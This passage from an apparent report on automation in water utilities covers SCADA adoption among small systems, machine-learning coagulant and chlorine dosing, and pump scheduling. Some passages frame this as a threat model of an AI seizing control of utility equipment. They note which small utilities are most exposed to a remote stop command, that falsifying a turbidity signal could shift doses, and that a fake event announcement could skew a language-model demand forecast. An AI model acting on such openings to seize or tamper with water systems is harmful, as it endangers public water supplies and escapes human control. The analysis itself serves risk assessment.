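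Even full SCADA does not put a utility above step 3, because people still choose the setpoints.

### How many small systems have SCADA

An AI would need a remote connection to a utility's equipment to seize control of it, so the share of small systems with SCADA matters. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* reports the most prominent figure, that 93% of North American water utilities have SCADA. This can be right for American community systems only if SCADA is common in very small places. About 40,000 of the 49,443 community systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and most of those serve 500 or fewer. Even if every larger system has SCADA, 91% of the 40,000 would also need it for the overall share to reach 93%.

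The figure looks even weaker given its source, *Report Reflects Critical Role of Data and Planning in Water Infrastructure Resilience* (Wallis-Lage, 2020). This article is about a survey by the engineering company Black & Veatch, whose water business Wallis-Lage ran. The figure therefore probably describes the people who answered the survey, who may not have been typical of North American utilities.

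Black & Veatch surveys the industry every year, and its *2020 Strategic Directions* (2020) rests on 279 online responses collected in March 2020. About 18% of respondents worked for consulting firms. Of those who gave a population figure, about 69% worked for organisations serving at least 100,000 people, yet fewer than 1% of American community systems are that large. The smallest size category was "less than 100,000", which groups a village of 200 people with a city of 90,000. The company gave no margin of error because it didn't know how far respondents had selected themselves.

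Massachusetts tried harder to reach small systems. In December 2021 its drinking water programme sent a cybersecurity survey to all of the state's roughly 1,600 public water systems. *Massachusetts Public Water System Cybersecurity Survey* (Hildick-Smith, Bulbul and Celona) analyses the 105 replies. It defines small systems as those serving 3,300 people or fewer, a narrower group than the small systems counted above.

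| People served | Systems in the state | Replies | Answered "N/A" on remote access to SCADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 or fewer | About 1,300 | 35 | 22 (63%) |
| 3,301 to 50,000 | 259 | 57 | 5 (9%) |
| Over 50,000 | 38 | 13 | 1 (8%) |

The last column shows how many systems answered "N/A" when asked whether they required remote access to their SCADA system. Hildick-Smith and colleagues presume that these systems had no SCADA. If so, about 37% of the small respondents had it, and more than 90% of the others did. If those shares held for community systems of each size across the country, about 47% of all community systems would have SCADA, roughly half the industry figure.

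That estimate is very uncertain. Fewer than 3% of the state's small systems replied, and the analysts thought that respondents were probably the utilities most interested in cybersecurity. Some small systems told the state they couldn't complete the survey because they had no computers. Both facts suggest that SCADA was rarer among the state's small systems than among those that replied. But 21 of the 105 respondents were places such as schools, workplaces and campgrounds, which are usually small, rather than community systems. At the extreme, these could account for 21 of the 22 small systems that answered "N/A", in which case nearly all of the small community systems that replied could have had SCADA.

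The survey also asked whether a utility could operate all its treatment and distribution processes manually if SCADA went down. A high percentage of respondents said yes, but the percentage was lower among small systems. The analysts found this somewhat surprising and suggested that small utilities might have saved money by buying less flexible controls. The difference may also be partly due to the question, which didn't apply to utilities without SCADA. The analysts counted only yes answers, and an operator at such a utility might reasonably have left the question blank or chosen another answer.

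"Manual" is also ambiguous. Hildick-Smith and colleagues point out that some operators might have been thinking of buttons on a local panel that still work through a networked PLC. If an intruder has reprogrammed that PLC, the buttons may not help, but a switch wired directly to the pump's motor starter would. Of the 61 utilities that said how often they practised manual operation, 26 did so at least once a quarter, 15 did so once a year, and 20 chose "other". The survey did not establish whether they practised with the whole system or only with parts of it.

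Counting SCADA systems again would be less useful than finding out how many small utilities have equipment that accepts remote commands, and how many can bypass it with a hard-wired switch. Many utilities could not reliably say whether their equipment accepts remote commands. *Cybersecurity* (2021), from WaterISAC, the sector's centre for sharing information about security threats, summarises an April 2021 survey of American water and wastewater utilities. Only 31% had identified all of their networked control equipment, and another 23% were working on it.

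Systems that serve more than 10,000 people supply 83% of everyone on community water. If about 91% of these systems have SCADA, as the Massachusetts replies suggest, then at least three-quarters of people on community water depend on a utility that has it, even if most of the country's utilities do not.

### Simple equipment that runs itself

"Low automation" can describe two kinds of utility. In one, people operate the equipment, so somebody has to be there to keep the water flowing. In the other, simple equipment runs itself and people come only to check it. A village well with a pressure switch, for example, is much less sophisticated than a city treatment plant but depends less on people from hour to hour.

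A sophisticated plant can also run with nobody there, as one does in Falmouth, Massachusetts. The town's Long Pond plant filters water from a reservoir for a system that serves 33,000 people in winter and more than 100,000 in summer. *Advanced Instruments, an Expert Staff* (2023), a profile in the trade magazine TPO, reports that five operators work a single daily shift and one remains on call overnight. The controls turn the town's water sources on and off according to tank levels. They also vary the plant's output between about 6,800 and 22,100 litres a minute to match demand, adjust the chemical feeds, and shut equipment down if the analysers detect a problem.

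The chief operator told TPO that Long Pond was the only plant of its grade in Massachusetts without staff around the clock. Although the plant is unstaffed for most of each day, it is on step 3 because people still choose the setpoints and test chemical doses in the laboratory every week. It also needs a good deal of skilled attention. When one flowmeter failed, the plant could no longer match its chemical doses to the flow, and engineers had to add a switch that let operators use four other meters instead.

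If a person starts a small utility's pump by hand, an AI could not command it and would have to deceive or persuade the operator. An AI could not command a float switch either, but nobody is on site to notice if the switch sticks. The most exposed small utility has simple equipment, a two-way connection and an operator who visits once a day. If someone sent the well pump a stop command an hour after the morning visit, the operator might not return for 23 hours, unless an alarm or a complaint brought them back sooner. In the town of 1,000 people, a tower filled to 9 metres would be empty after about 22 hours.

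A utility can connect such a well by adding a modem and a relay to the existing pump and switch, which costs far less than hiring another operator. Staff shortages make this more attractive, particularly for a contractor with eight wells to visit. They give utilities much less reason to use machine learning, because with a single pump and a steady chlorine dose there are few decisions a model could improve.

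## Machine learning for chemical dosing in drinking water treatment

Coagulation makes a river-water plant harder to run than a village well, and AI researchers have studied it more than any other part of water treatment. Chowdhury (2025), in *Machine Learning (ML) Applications in Water Treatment*, counted at least 91 studies of AI in water treatment since 1997, 41 of them on coagulation. Some utilities in East Asia now let a model control the chemical feeder.

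### Why the right dose is hard to find

Fine particles in river water usually carry a negative charge, so they repel each other and stay suspended. A coagulant neutralises the charge, and at higher doses it also forms a sticky solid that traps particles as it sinks. The right dose depends on the type of particles as well as their number. Two equally cloudy samples can need different doses if one contains clay from a storm and the other contains algae.

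A plant that treats 50,000 cubic metres of water a day with 30 milligrams of coagulant per litre uses 1,500 kilograms of coagulant a day. If a storm raises the right dose to 45 milligrams per litre, the plant needs 2,250 kilograms a day.

If operators add too little coagulant, the flocs form poorly and cloudy water reaches the filters, which clog sooner and may let germs through. Adding too much wastes coagulant and produces more sludge. A large overdose can reverse the particles' charge, so that they repel each other again and the water stays cloudy.

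An underdose can cost far more than an overdose. If coagulant costs 40 cents a kilogram, adding 10% too much at this plant costs $60 a day, but adding too little could force the utility to tell a whole city to boil its water. Operators therefore have good reason to add extra, and *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they often do, to be sure of meeting water standards.

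The jar test helps operators choose a dose, but it is slow. *Random Forest Model for Optimizing Coagulant Doses in Drinking Water Treatment* (Gonzales Medina, Carlos Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure at a plant in Arequipa, Peru. Staff fill two-litre jars with raw water, add the chemicals and stir at 300 revolutions a minute for 15 seconds. They let the jars stand for ten minutes, then stir them fast for 30 seconds and slowly for half an hour, and leave them to settle for another half hour. The test takes about 71 minutes, and the river may have changed again by the time it ends.

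Staff then measure each jar's turbidity, or cloudiness, in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). Six jars with doses of 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45 milligrams per litre might end at 3, 1.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 NTU. If the target is 1 NTU, 30 milligrams per litre is enough. A cautious operator might choose 35, which would use another 250 kilograms of the chemical a day at the 50,000-cubic-metre plant.

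The plant shows the effect of a dose even more slowly than the jar test. If water spends half an hour in the mixing tanks and three hours in the settling basin, operators see the effect of a new dose only after three and a half hours. By then, another 7,300 cubic metres have received the same dose.

### How a learned controller sets the dose

K-water's Hwaseong plant supplies about 260,000 cubic metres a day. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, reports that operators setting doses by hand needed more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the river. The plant's software now repeats its analysis every one to five minutes.

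The software starts with sensor readings. K-water's engineers considered 26 inputs, including algae counts and organic carbon, and tried combinations of up to nine. According to *AI and Digital Twin Water Treatment Plant*, a set of K-water lecture slides, they chose four: turbidity, pH, electrical conductivity and temperature. A filter smooths the readings and removes sudden spikes that probably come from faulty measurements.

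The software then assigns the water to one of ten classes, each with its own model. Shin's examples include normal water, high turbidity, heavy rain and excessive algae. Separate models are useful because the same turbidity can require different doses in different conditions. The four inputs don't include an algae count, but the software can probably recognise a bloom from the pH, which rises when algae photosynthesise. K-water trained the models on one to three years of operating and experimental data.

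The model for the chosen class predicts a dose. At the 50,000-cubic-metre plant, a similar model might respond to a storm by raising the dose from 30 to 38 milligrams per litre. Engineers can program limits that apply whatever the model predicts, such as a dose between 20 and 50 milligrams per litre and a change of at most 1 milligram per litre every five minutes. The increase to 38 would then take 40 minutes. If these limits are in the PLC, a fault in the model can't remove them.

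The controller also needs to correct its own mistakes. Hwaseong's target for settled water is 0.5 NTU. If the water leaving the basin measures 0.7, the controller can add a little more coagulant, but it must then wait for the result. With a delay of three and a half hours, a controller that raised the dose every five minutes would make 42 increases before the effect of the first could be measured. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid data and knowledge driven approach for determining coagulant dosing*, reduce this problem by using a neural network to predict the turbidity of the outgoing water as well as the dose. Their controller combines these predictions with feedback from measurements.

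Finally, the controller converts the dose into a command for the feeder. The plant treats about 2,083 cubic metres an hour, so a dose of 38 milligrams per litre requires 79 kilograms of coagulant an hour.

At Hwaseong, operators don't need to approve each new dose, though the lecture slides say they intervene when necessary.

### What a model can learn from operators

According to the lecture slides, K-water's models matched past doses with an R² of 0.90 to 0.99 on test data, depending on the class of water and the coagulant. An R² of 1 is a perfect match. A high score means that a model closely reproduces the plant's past decisions, whether or not those decisions were good.

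In the jar-test example, 30 milligrams was enough but the operator chose 35. A model that copied this operator perfectly would also predict 35 and get an R² of 1. If the plant's records include no case where similar water received 30 milligrams, they can't show that the smaller dose would have worked.

The records can also be misleading about cause and effect. Operators add more coagulant when the river is dirty, and dirty rivers often produce cloudier settled water. High doses therefore tend to appear alongside cloudier water, and a naive model might predict that adding coagulant makes water cloudier.

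A model that closely copies operators' dosing may save little coagulant. *정수처리공정에서의 빅데이터와 활용방안* (형, 2024), a presentation on big data in water treatment by a researcher at K-water's research institute, compared a model's doses with those that operators had used at one plant between August and November. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees trained on different samples of the data. The operators had used 386,300 kilograms of coagulant, and the model would have used 383,919, or 0.6% less. The model didn't control any equipment in this test, so the result doesn't show whether the water would have been equally clear.

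A model trained to copy many operators' dosing decisions can still be useful, because it can even out the differences between shifts and respond at night without waiting for a laboratory test. But someone has to try a smaller dose to find out whether it would work.

Jar tests provide a safe way to do so, because staff can give the same water several different doses. In Taiwan, Huang and colleagues trained their model on jar test results for different raw water and operating conditions. The model predicts how clear the settled water will be, and their system then searches for the cheapest combination of dose and mixing speed that meets the standard. In on-site evaluations, they found that the system used 33.7% less coagulant and 81.4% less energy for mixing. They say that earlier models based on past practice saved at most 10% of the coagulant.

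This supports the idea that learning from outcomes can reveal savings that copying operators would miss. But the size of the saving also depends on how much the operators had been overdosing. Jar tests also don't fully reproduce conditions in a plant, because water in a large basin mixes less evenly and currents can carry flocs out of the basin before they settle.

### Results at working plants

Live trials provide better evidence than offline predictions because the model's doses affect real water. The best evidence would come from a plant with two parallel treatment lines, where operators set the dose on one and a model sets it on the other. Both lines would receive the same river water, so its quality couldn't explain a difference in chemical use. Most published results come from weaker comparisons.

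In December 2025, the Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology (KICT) announced a 12-week trial of a system in which seven AI models predict coagulant doses every hour. According to Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*, the system tests each prediction in a digital twin, a computer simulation of the plant, before using the results to control the real plant. This check could catch a dose that would leave the water cloudy, but it might miss an error that affects both the models and the simulation, such as a faulty turbidity reading.

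The Wolpyeong plant in Daejeon, South Korea, has a simpler system that measures turbidity, pH, temperature and other indicators, then sets the coagulant dose automatically. The city's waterworks announced that the system would be in full operation from May 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System* gives a saving of 5%, but this was a forecast, so it isn't evidence that the system works.

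In a study of a plant in China, Wang and colleagues combined neural networks with an expert system, a set of rules based on human knowledge. Rules can guide a controller in situations that are rare in the data.

| Plant | Size | Period | Compared with | Coagulant use | Who sets the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwaseong, South Korea | 260,000 m³ a day | First dosing project, 2019–20 | Baseline not given | 4% lower | Software; operators can intervene |
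| KICT trial, South Korea | One plant, size not announced | 12 weeks | "Previous methods" | 6.88% lower | Software, after a simulated test |
| Wolpyeong, South Korea | One plant, size not announced | From May 2025 | Average dose | About 5% lower (forecast) | Software |
| Wang and colleagues, China | One plant | All of 2023 | 2021 | 27.96% lower | Software with expert rules |

The software at Hwaseong, at Wolpyeong and in the KICT trial applies doses automatically, and none of the three descriptions mentions operators approving each dose. Wang and colleagues call theirs a dosing control system, which suggests that it also acts without approval.

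The Chinese saving is by far the largest in the table. The average coagulant dose fell by 7.83 milligrams per litre, which implies a drop from about 28 to 20. At a plant treating 50,000 cubic metres a day, this would save about 390 kilograms a day. But the two averages come from different years, and operators would have needed less coagulant anyway if the raw water was cleaner in 2023. The relative variation in the clarity of the outgoing water also fell by 5.58%, which suggests that the lower doses did not make the plant's results more erratic.

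Wang and colleagues also report an average error of 1.61% in predicting the dose. This error measures how well the neural network fits the data and has no direct connection with the 28% saving. If the network reproduced earlier doses that closely, most of the saving probably came from something else, such as the feedback, the expert rules or cleaner water.

KICT's 6.88% figure is backed by an official performance test, after which the Korea Water Technology Certification Institute issued a certificate. However, 12 weeks can't cover a full year's changes in a river, and the announcement doesn't explain what the "previous methods" were. It gives the treated water's turbidity as 1 NTU or less, which probably refers to settled water before filtration, since Hwaseong's finished water is around 0.04 NTU.

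Together, these trials make it likely that automatic dosing can save some coagulant without making the treated water noticeably cloudier. They don't establish a typical saving. A plant whose operators already dose carefully has less to gain than one whose operators routinely add a third too much.

### Why K-water reports both 4% and 14%

K-water's 4% saving is in coagulant. According to the lecture slides, it comes from better dosing and is worth about 10 million won (roughly $7,000) a year. Shin links the same percentage to K-water's first chemical-dosing project, in 2019 and 2020, before the plant-wide AI pilot began in 2021. The figure may be partly an estimate, because the slides also describe savings of 4% or more as possible.

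The 14% figure is the reduction in "chemical usage" at the whole plant. It appears in Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an international scheme that certifies infrastructure. SGS (2026), the company that assessed the plant for the scheme, says the reduction has occurred since the plant began operating. Neither source lists the chemicals or gives the amount used before the reduction. The figure presumably covers chlorine and other chemicals as well as coagulant.

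Both figures could be correct. If coagulant made up half of all chemical use and fell by 4%, a 24% fall in the other chemicals would produce an overall reduction of 14%. The coagulant saving may also have grown after 2020. But the 14% may include the effects of other changes at the plant, so it can't be used to determine how much coagulant the dosing models save.

The World Economic Forum's *Factories of the Future Show How to Apply AI to Benefit People* (2023) gives a third figure for K-water, a 19% reduction in chemical usage, again without a baseline. The difference between 19% and 14% could reflect a change in performance or a different way of counting. The 4% figure is the most relevant of the three to coagulant dosing alone, but it is also weak evidence because it has no published baseline.

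### Chlorine at a small plant

Chlorine is easier to control than coagulant because an instrument can measure how much remains in the water soon after dosing. K-water's lecture slides give chlorine dosing as an example of a task for ordinary automation, in which feedback holds the chlorine in finished water at 0.8 milligrams per litre. But Shin's newer presentation includes chlorine among the processes under AI control, with a model that predicts how much will evaporate.

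Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, while too much gives water an unpleasant taste and produces more disinfection by-products, chemicals that form when chlorine reacts with organic matter. Some of these by-products may increase the risk of cancer.

In *Hybrid machine learning model for disinfectant dosing in small-scale water treatment*, Sato, Belo and colleagues (2025) tested models for chlorine and fluoride dosing at a plant in Brazabrantes, Brazil. The plant draws about 14 litres a second from a river, or 1,200 cubic metres a day if it runs continuously. Its data from October 2022 to July 2024 had many gaps, which the researchers filled by separating each series of measurements into a long-term trend, a repeating pattern and leftover variation. The dosing models were simple enough that the researchers planned to run them on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

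All the tests were offline. For chlorine, the best model's typical error was 0.07 milligrams per litre in the researchers' internal tests, 0.15 on separate data from late 2022, and 0.40 on data from April 2024. The plant aims to keep between 0.2 and 1.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre in the treated water. An error in the dose changes the remaining chlorine by a similar amount, so an error of 0.40 could shift it by half the width of that range.

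Even the better results may overstate the model's accuracy. The plant recorded data only every 15 minutes until May 2023, so the researchers had to fill in most of the minute-by-minute values for 2022. The average flow was less than half of the plant's operating rate, which suggests the plant was idle much of the time. When no water is flowing, it is easy to predict a dose near zero, and these predictions raise the model's R².

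Sato and colleagues estimate that better dosing would reduce two groups of disinfection by-products, trihalomethanes by about 450 grams a month and haloacetic acids by about 800 grams a month. They calculated these reductions by assuming that by-products fall in proportion to the chlorine dose, and did not measure them in treated water. According to the plant's records, about 99% of its chlorine readings were already within the recommended range, so there was limited room to make the water safer.

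The model might also be of little use to most small American systems. The researchers excluded groundwater, which most of those systems rely on, because its chemistry is too different. A small plant on a river has more to gain, but it would first need reliable sensors, a controllable feeder and enough past data to train a model.

### Sensor drift and unfamiliar water

A dosing model can fail even if its software works, because it depends on sensor readings, which drift as sensors age or get dirty. If a fouled turbidity sensor's reading gradually rises from 6 to 12 NTU while the river stays the same, the model may add coagulant for dirt that isn't there. A data filter that removes sudden spikes won't catch such a slow change, and a stricter one could discard real jumps in turbidity during a storm.

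Drift affects ordinary feedback too. Suppose a chlorine sensor reads 0.2 milligrams per litre too low. A controller set to 0.8 will keep adding chlorine until the sensor reads 0.8, by which point the water contains 1.0. An operator with a handheld meter could find the error in a few minutes, so automatic dosing still needs routine checks by hand.

A person or AI that could falsify the turbidity signal could also make the model change the dose without logging in to the model or the feeder. Limits in the PLC and the feeder's capacity would still restrict the change.

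Unfamiliar water is a different problem, because the readings may be accurate but unlike anything in the training data. Gonzales Medina and colleagues trained a random forest on 2,556 jar tests from Arequipa. Its R² was 0.92 on the training data but only 0.76 on unseen data. They designed it for river water with turbidity below 150 NTU because they had too few examples above that level. In January and February, the river's turbidity can reach 500 to 3,600 NTU.

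A random forest is particularly poor at going beyond its data because it averages results from its training records. It can't predict settled water cloudier than the worst example in those records, so during an extreme flood it could make an inadequate dose look adequate. In Arequipa, the model only advises operators, who can ignore it. Gonzales Medina and colleagues tested it from March to August 2023, in water of up to 150 NTU, so the tests didn't include the most difficult season.

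The way researchers split their data can hide this weakness. If they choose test samples at random, the model may train on Monday's and Wednesday's water and then be tested on Tuesday's, which is almost the same. Training on earlier data and testing on later data is more like real operation. Zhang, Taylor and colleagues compared the two methods in *Enhancing coagulation prediction in water treatment*, using three years of data from a Texas plant, and found that the models were less accurate when the data were split by time.

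Their solution was to give incoming water a similarity score for how closely it resembles the training data. The system uses the score to choose among three models and makes recommendations through a digital twin of the plant. A utility could also use such a score to decide when to stop automatic dosing and call an operator. But a low score doesn't indicate the right dose, and a drifting sensor might still produce readings that resemble the training data.

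Storms are therefore a major reason to automate dosing and a hard test of it. Blue Dot Network says Hwaseong's system "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises". K-water's separate models for heavy rain and high turbidity should help, and a model that updates every few minutes can respond much faster than a jar test. But the system's published savings don't show how it would perform in a flood worse than any in its data. If it failed in such a flood, operators who had not chosen a dose for months would have to choose one in the most difficult conditions.

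## Computer scheduling of pumps

Deciding when to run pumps is easier for software than choosing a coagulant dose, because the physics of lifting water is well understood and a town's water use follows much the same pattern every day. To choose a dose, software must predict how river water will react with a chemical. Some utilities had handed pump scheduling to software by 2004, 15 years before K-water's first chemical-dosing project.

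### The scheduling problem

Pumps account for 89% of a typical water system's electricity use, according to Derceto (2009), a company that sells pump-scheduling software. A utility therefore wants to choose which pumps run each hour to minimize its electricity costs. The schedule must keep tank levels and pipe pressures within limits and avoid switching pumps on and off so often that they wear out.

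The tank level follows from a simple balance:

V(t+1) = V(t) + Q(t) − D(t)

Here V(t) is the volume of water in the tank at the start of hour t, Q(t) is the volume the pumps add during that hour, and D(t) is the volume customers use, all in cubic metres. If a tank holds 3,000 cubic metres, gains 500 and loses 400, it holds 3,100 an hour later.

The electricity needed to pump the water is:

E(t) = ρ × g × H × Q(t) ÷ (3,600,000 × η)

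E(t) is the energy in kilowatt-hours, ρ is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre) and g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared). H is the height in metres that the pump must lift the water, plus an allowance for friction in the pipes. η is the efficiency, the fraction of the electricity that does useful lifting, and 3,600,000 is the number of joules in a kilowatt-hour. The day's bill is the sum of p(t) × E(t) over 24 hours, where p(t) is the price of a kilowatt-hour in hour t.

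Even a small system has far too many possible schedules to check one by one. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski, 2022) describes a utility with four pumps of different sizes that usually runs one at a time. Each hour it has five choices, including running none, which makes about 60 quadrillion possible schedules a day. Its operators follow a simple routine. They fill the tanks before water use peaks, then let the level fall during the day so that the water doesn't stand too long. They keep at least 3 metres of water in the 10-metre tanks as a reserve, and generally start each pump no more than once a day.

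### What a cheaper tariff can save

Suppose a utility lifts 10,000 cubic metres of water a day by 60 metres, with pumps that are 70% efficient. The formula gives about 2,340 kilowatt-hours a day. Electricity costs 16 cents a kilowatt-hour from 7 am to 11 pm and 8 cents at night. Customers use 80% of the water during the expensive hours, and the pumps match that demand as it occurs, so the bill is about $340 a day.

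If the utility moves 40% of its pumping from day to night, it buys about 935 kilowatt-hours a day for 8 cents less each. That saves $75 a day, or about $27,000 a year, which is 22% of the bill.

The tank's size limits how much pumping the utility can move to the night. The utility would pump 4,000 cubic metres at night for use the next day, so the tank must hold that much between its lowest and highest permitted levels. With only 1,500 cubic metres of space, the utility could move 15% of its pumping and save $28 a day. The pumps must also be able to deliver 6,000 cubic metres in eight hours, or 750 an hour, although a steady 417 an hour would meet the day's demand.

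A small town has much less to gain. In the town of 1,000 people described earlier, the tower holds only 90 cubic metres between its two setpoints. With the same lift and prices, the town could save about $600 a year, which would hardly pay for the software.

### Four ways to run the pumps

| Method | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Level switches | A level sensor and fixed setpoints | Ignores prices. A stuck sensor can leave a pump on or off. |
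| Mathematical optimisation | Electricity prices, a demand forecast, and a model of the pumps and tanks | The plan becomes wrong when demand differs from the forecast. |
| Model predictive control | The same, plus live tank levels and a fast enough calculation | Errors in the model can take a tank past its limits. |
| Reinforcement learning | A simulator or years of operating records, and a formula that scores each action | The software may learn behaviour that works only in the simulator. |

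Boukas, Burtin and colleagues describe in *Exploiting the flexibility potential of water distribution networks* how level switches controlled the pumps at the Stembert treatment station in Belgium before a pilot project. One large pump ran when the reservoir it drew from was between 2.8 and 4.2 metres deep, and a second ran as well above 4.2 metres. Pumping stopped if that reservoir fell below 2.8 metres or the one being filled rose above 4.78 metres. Rules like these are robust because they need no forecast, but they make poor use of storage. Bakker, Verberk and colleagues explain in *Higher energy efficiency and better water quality* that under level control the flow into a reservoir follows the flow out with a lag of two to four hours. Much of the pumping therefore happens in the daytime, when electricity is expensive.

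Mathematical optimisation plans a whole day at once. The program represents each pump in each hour as 1 (on) or 0 (off) and searches for the cheapest combination that stays within the limits. It can discard large groups of schedules without examining each one, for example when the first few hours already cost more than the best complete schedule found so far. Menke (2016) cites earlier work in which optimal scheduling cut energy costs by 10% to 20%.

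Pump schedules are difficult to calculate because pressure and flow are not proportional, and because each pump affects the conditions in which the others work. Researchers often simplify the network to make the problem manageable, but the real network may not behave as the resulting schedule assumes. A detailed simulation can take too long. *Fast Pump Scheduling Method for Optimum Energy Cost* cites a 2014 method that needed about four hours to produce a set of 24-hour schedules for one benchmark network.

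Model predictive control also makes a plan for the next day or two, but it carries out only the first step. It then measures the tank levels, updates the forecast and plans again. If customers use 500 cubic metres in an hour instead of the expected 400, the tank ends up with 100 cubic metres less than planned, and the next plan can replace that water in the cheapest hour available. *Minimizing Pumping Energy Cost in Real-time Operations of Water Distribution Systems* (Wang, Yok and colleagues, 2020) found, in a simulation of a benchmark network called Richmond Pruned, that this approach cost significantly less than switching pumps at fixed tank levels.

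Better forecasts of water use appear to matter more than better forecasts of electricity prices. In *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems*, Kley-Holsteg (2026) tested scheduling methods in a numerical study using a German water supplier's records, with 2025 as the test year. The best schedule cost up to 9% less than one that ignored electricity prices. Planning for a range of forecasts instead of a single one mainly made operation more reliable and did little to reduce the average cost.

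A program that minimises cost tends to let the tank run low before a period of cheap electricity, so someone must decide how low is acceptable. Kley-Holsteg set the ordinary lower limit at enough water for about an hour of unusually high demand with no water coming in. That might suit a utility with staff close by, but a contractor who needs three hours to reach a failed pump would want a larger reserve, which would reduce the savings.

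In reinforcement learning, software tries different actions, receives a score for each, and learns which actions lead to high scores. Trying random pump commands on a real water system could empty a tank or damage the equipment, so Donâncio and colleagues released a simulator along with three years of a utility's minute-by-minute operating records.

They also had to write the scoring formula by hand. It rewards efficient pumping and penalises low tanks and frequent switching. It also gives a bonus the first time each day that the water level falls below 6 metres, because water goes stale if the tank stays full. Without that bonus, the software could score well while the water quality got worse.

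*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with ordinary tank-level rules over 20 simulated episodes. The learned controller was better at meeting demand and avoiding overflows, but the score did not include electricity costs. Each episode took about 73 seconds to simulate, so 1,000 would take about 20 hours. The researchers warn that strong performance in their simulators does not guarantee the same in a real system.

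### A simulation of Randers, Denmark

*A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) describes a method intended to keep tanks within their limits even when the controller's predictions are wrong. The method was tested only in simulation, on part of the network in Randers, a city of about 64,000 people, where two of the pumping stations supply three tanks.

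Their model predicts the tank levels one hour ahead:

h(t+1) = A × h(t) + B₁ × u(t) + B₂ × d(t) + w(t)

h(t) is the set of tank levels, u(t) is the flow from each pumping station, d(t) is the forecast demand, and w(t) is the error in the prediction. A, B₁ and B₂ are tables of fixed numbers that the researchers fitted to a detailed hydraulic simulation. Every hour, the controller plans pumping for the next 24 hours. It must keep the tanks at least half full as an emergency reserve, and neither station can pump more than 100 litres a second.

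Ordinary predictive control plans as if the error w(t) will be zero. A common precaution is a fixed safety margin that keeps the plan slightly inside the real limits. The robust method also calculates how the pumps would respond to errors as they occur, and searches for a plan that stays within the limits for every error in an assumed range.

The researchers ran each controller for 100 simulated days under three sets of conditions. In normal conditions, the errors were random. In challenging conditions, they always pushed the tank levels in opposite directions, and in extreme conditions they did so always at their maximum size. The results below include errors in the demand forecast of up to 10% of peak demand. Each cell gives the average daily electricity cost and the total number of times a tank level went outside its limits.

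| Conditions | Ordinary predictive control | Fixed safety margin | Robust control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | €395; 378 violations | €422; none | €457; none |
| Challenging | €769; 2,214 violations | €769; 1,769 violations | €705; 17 violations |
| Extreme | €765; 2,298 violations | €759; 2,240 violations | €755; 2,068 violations |

In normal conditions, robust control cost 8.5% more than the fixed margin and was no more reliable. In challenging conditions, it nearly eliminated violations and was also the cheapest method. In extreme conditions, every method failed because the pumps did not have enough capacity to correct the errors. A violation here means, for example, that a tank was less than half full, so customers would not necessarily have noticed.

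Apart from the added errors, the simulation used the same simplified equation that the controllers used for planning. A real network could go wrong in ways that this equation leaves out. Ürkmez and colleagues compared the robust method only with other kinds of predictive control, so their results don't show how much money it would save Randers compared with level switches or its current operation.

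### A language model that forecasts demand

*WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to predict water use from descriptions of local events, such as a student gathering. The model rates expected use in each area on a five-level scale for up to six hours ahead, and a small neural network uses these predictions to set pump speeds and valves. The researchers did not let the language model control the equipment directly, because it might choose physically impossible settings or respond too slowly.

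The system was tested on NET3, a simulated benchmark network with 92 points where customers draw water. The target pressure was 60 pounds per square inch, with a minimum of 20 and a maximum of 100.

| Controller | Pressure too high | Pressure too low | Energy used per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator's built-in rules | 93.5% of readings | 3.1% | 30.0 MWh |
| Neural network alone | 19.6% | 17.7% | 2.96 MWh |
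| With two-hour forecasts from the language model | 13.0% | 20.5% | 2.03 MWh |
| With six-hour forecasts from the language model | 7.6% | 15.0% | 0.85 MWh |

With six-hour forecasts, the system used 71% less energy than the neural network alone. But no utility could accept its performance, because pressure was below 20 pounds per square inch in 15% of readings, and Washington State requires at least that much even during firefighting. The built-in rules are also a poor baseline, since they kept pressure above the upper limit almost all the time.

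The forecasts probably had an unfair advantage too. ChatGPT-4o wrote the event descriptions after seeing the actual water use, so they contained clues that a real event calendar would not. Wen and colleagues made the forecasts in a separate session, but the descriptions still contained those clues. Differences in training may also explain some of the improvement. The neural network with six-hour forecasts adjusted itself in steps 25 times larger than the network without forecasts did, over the same number of passes through the data, so the network without forecasts may have learned less. Finally, the paper gives the energy use of the same six-hour system as 0.85 megawatt-hours in one place and 0.34 in another.

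The study therefore provides little evidence that language models would help a utility save energy. But it shows how a language model could influence pumps without authority to command them. In a system like this, a false announcement of a large event could raise the demand forecast and change how the pumps run.

### Software in charge of real pumps

The Netherlands began to automate its water systems in the 1970s, starting with small ones, where replacing operators with PLCs made the most economic sense. Bakker and colleagues report that by 2011 every Dutch water supply system ran unmanned, and about half used model predictive control. This software forecasts demand, typically for the next 48 hours, and sets the flow from the treatment plant. By 2012 it controlled 57% of the water supplied in the country, according to *Advanced control of a water supply system*, by Bakker, Rajewicz and colleagues.

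These systems were on step 5 of the automation scale if someone in a central control room was watching, and on step 6 if nobody was on duty. Either way, Dutch utilities gave software a high level of authority over pumping more than a decade ago. Most of that software needed only a demand forecast and a fairly simple calculation.

In the first half of 2011, the Dutch researchers compared a week of predictive control with a week of level control at each of five working systems, which served between 30,000 and 290,000 people. The journal version of the study, *Better water quality and higher energy efficiency* (Bakker and Vreeburg, 2013), reports that predictive control cut energy use by 1.0% to 5.3% and energy costs by 1.7% to 7.4%.

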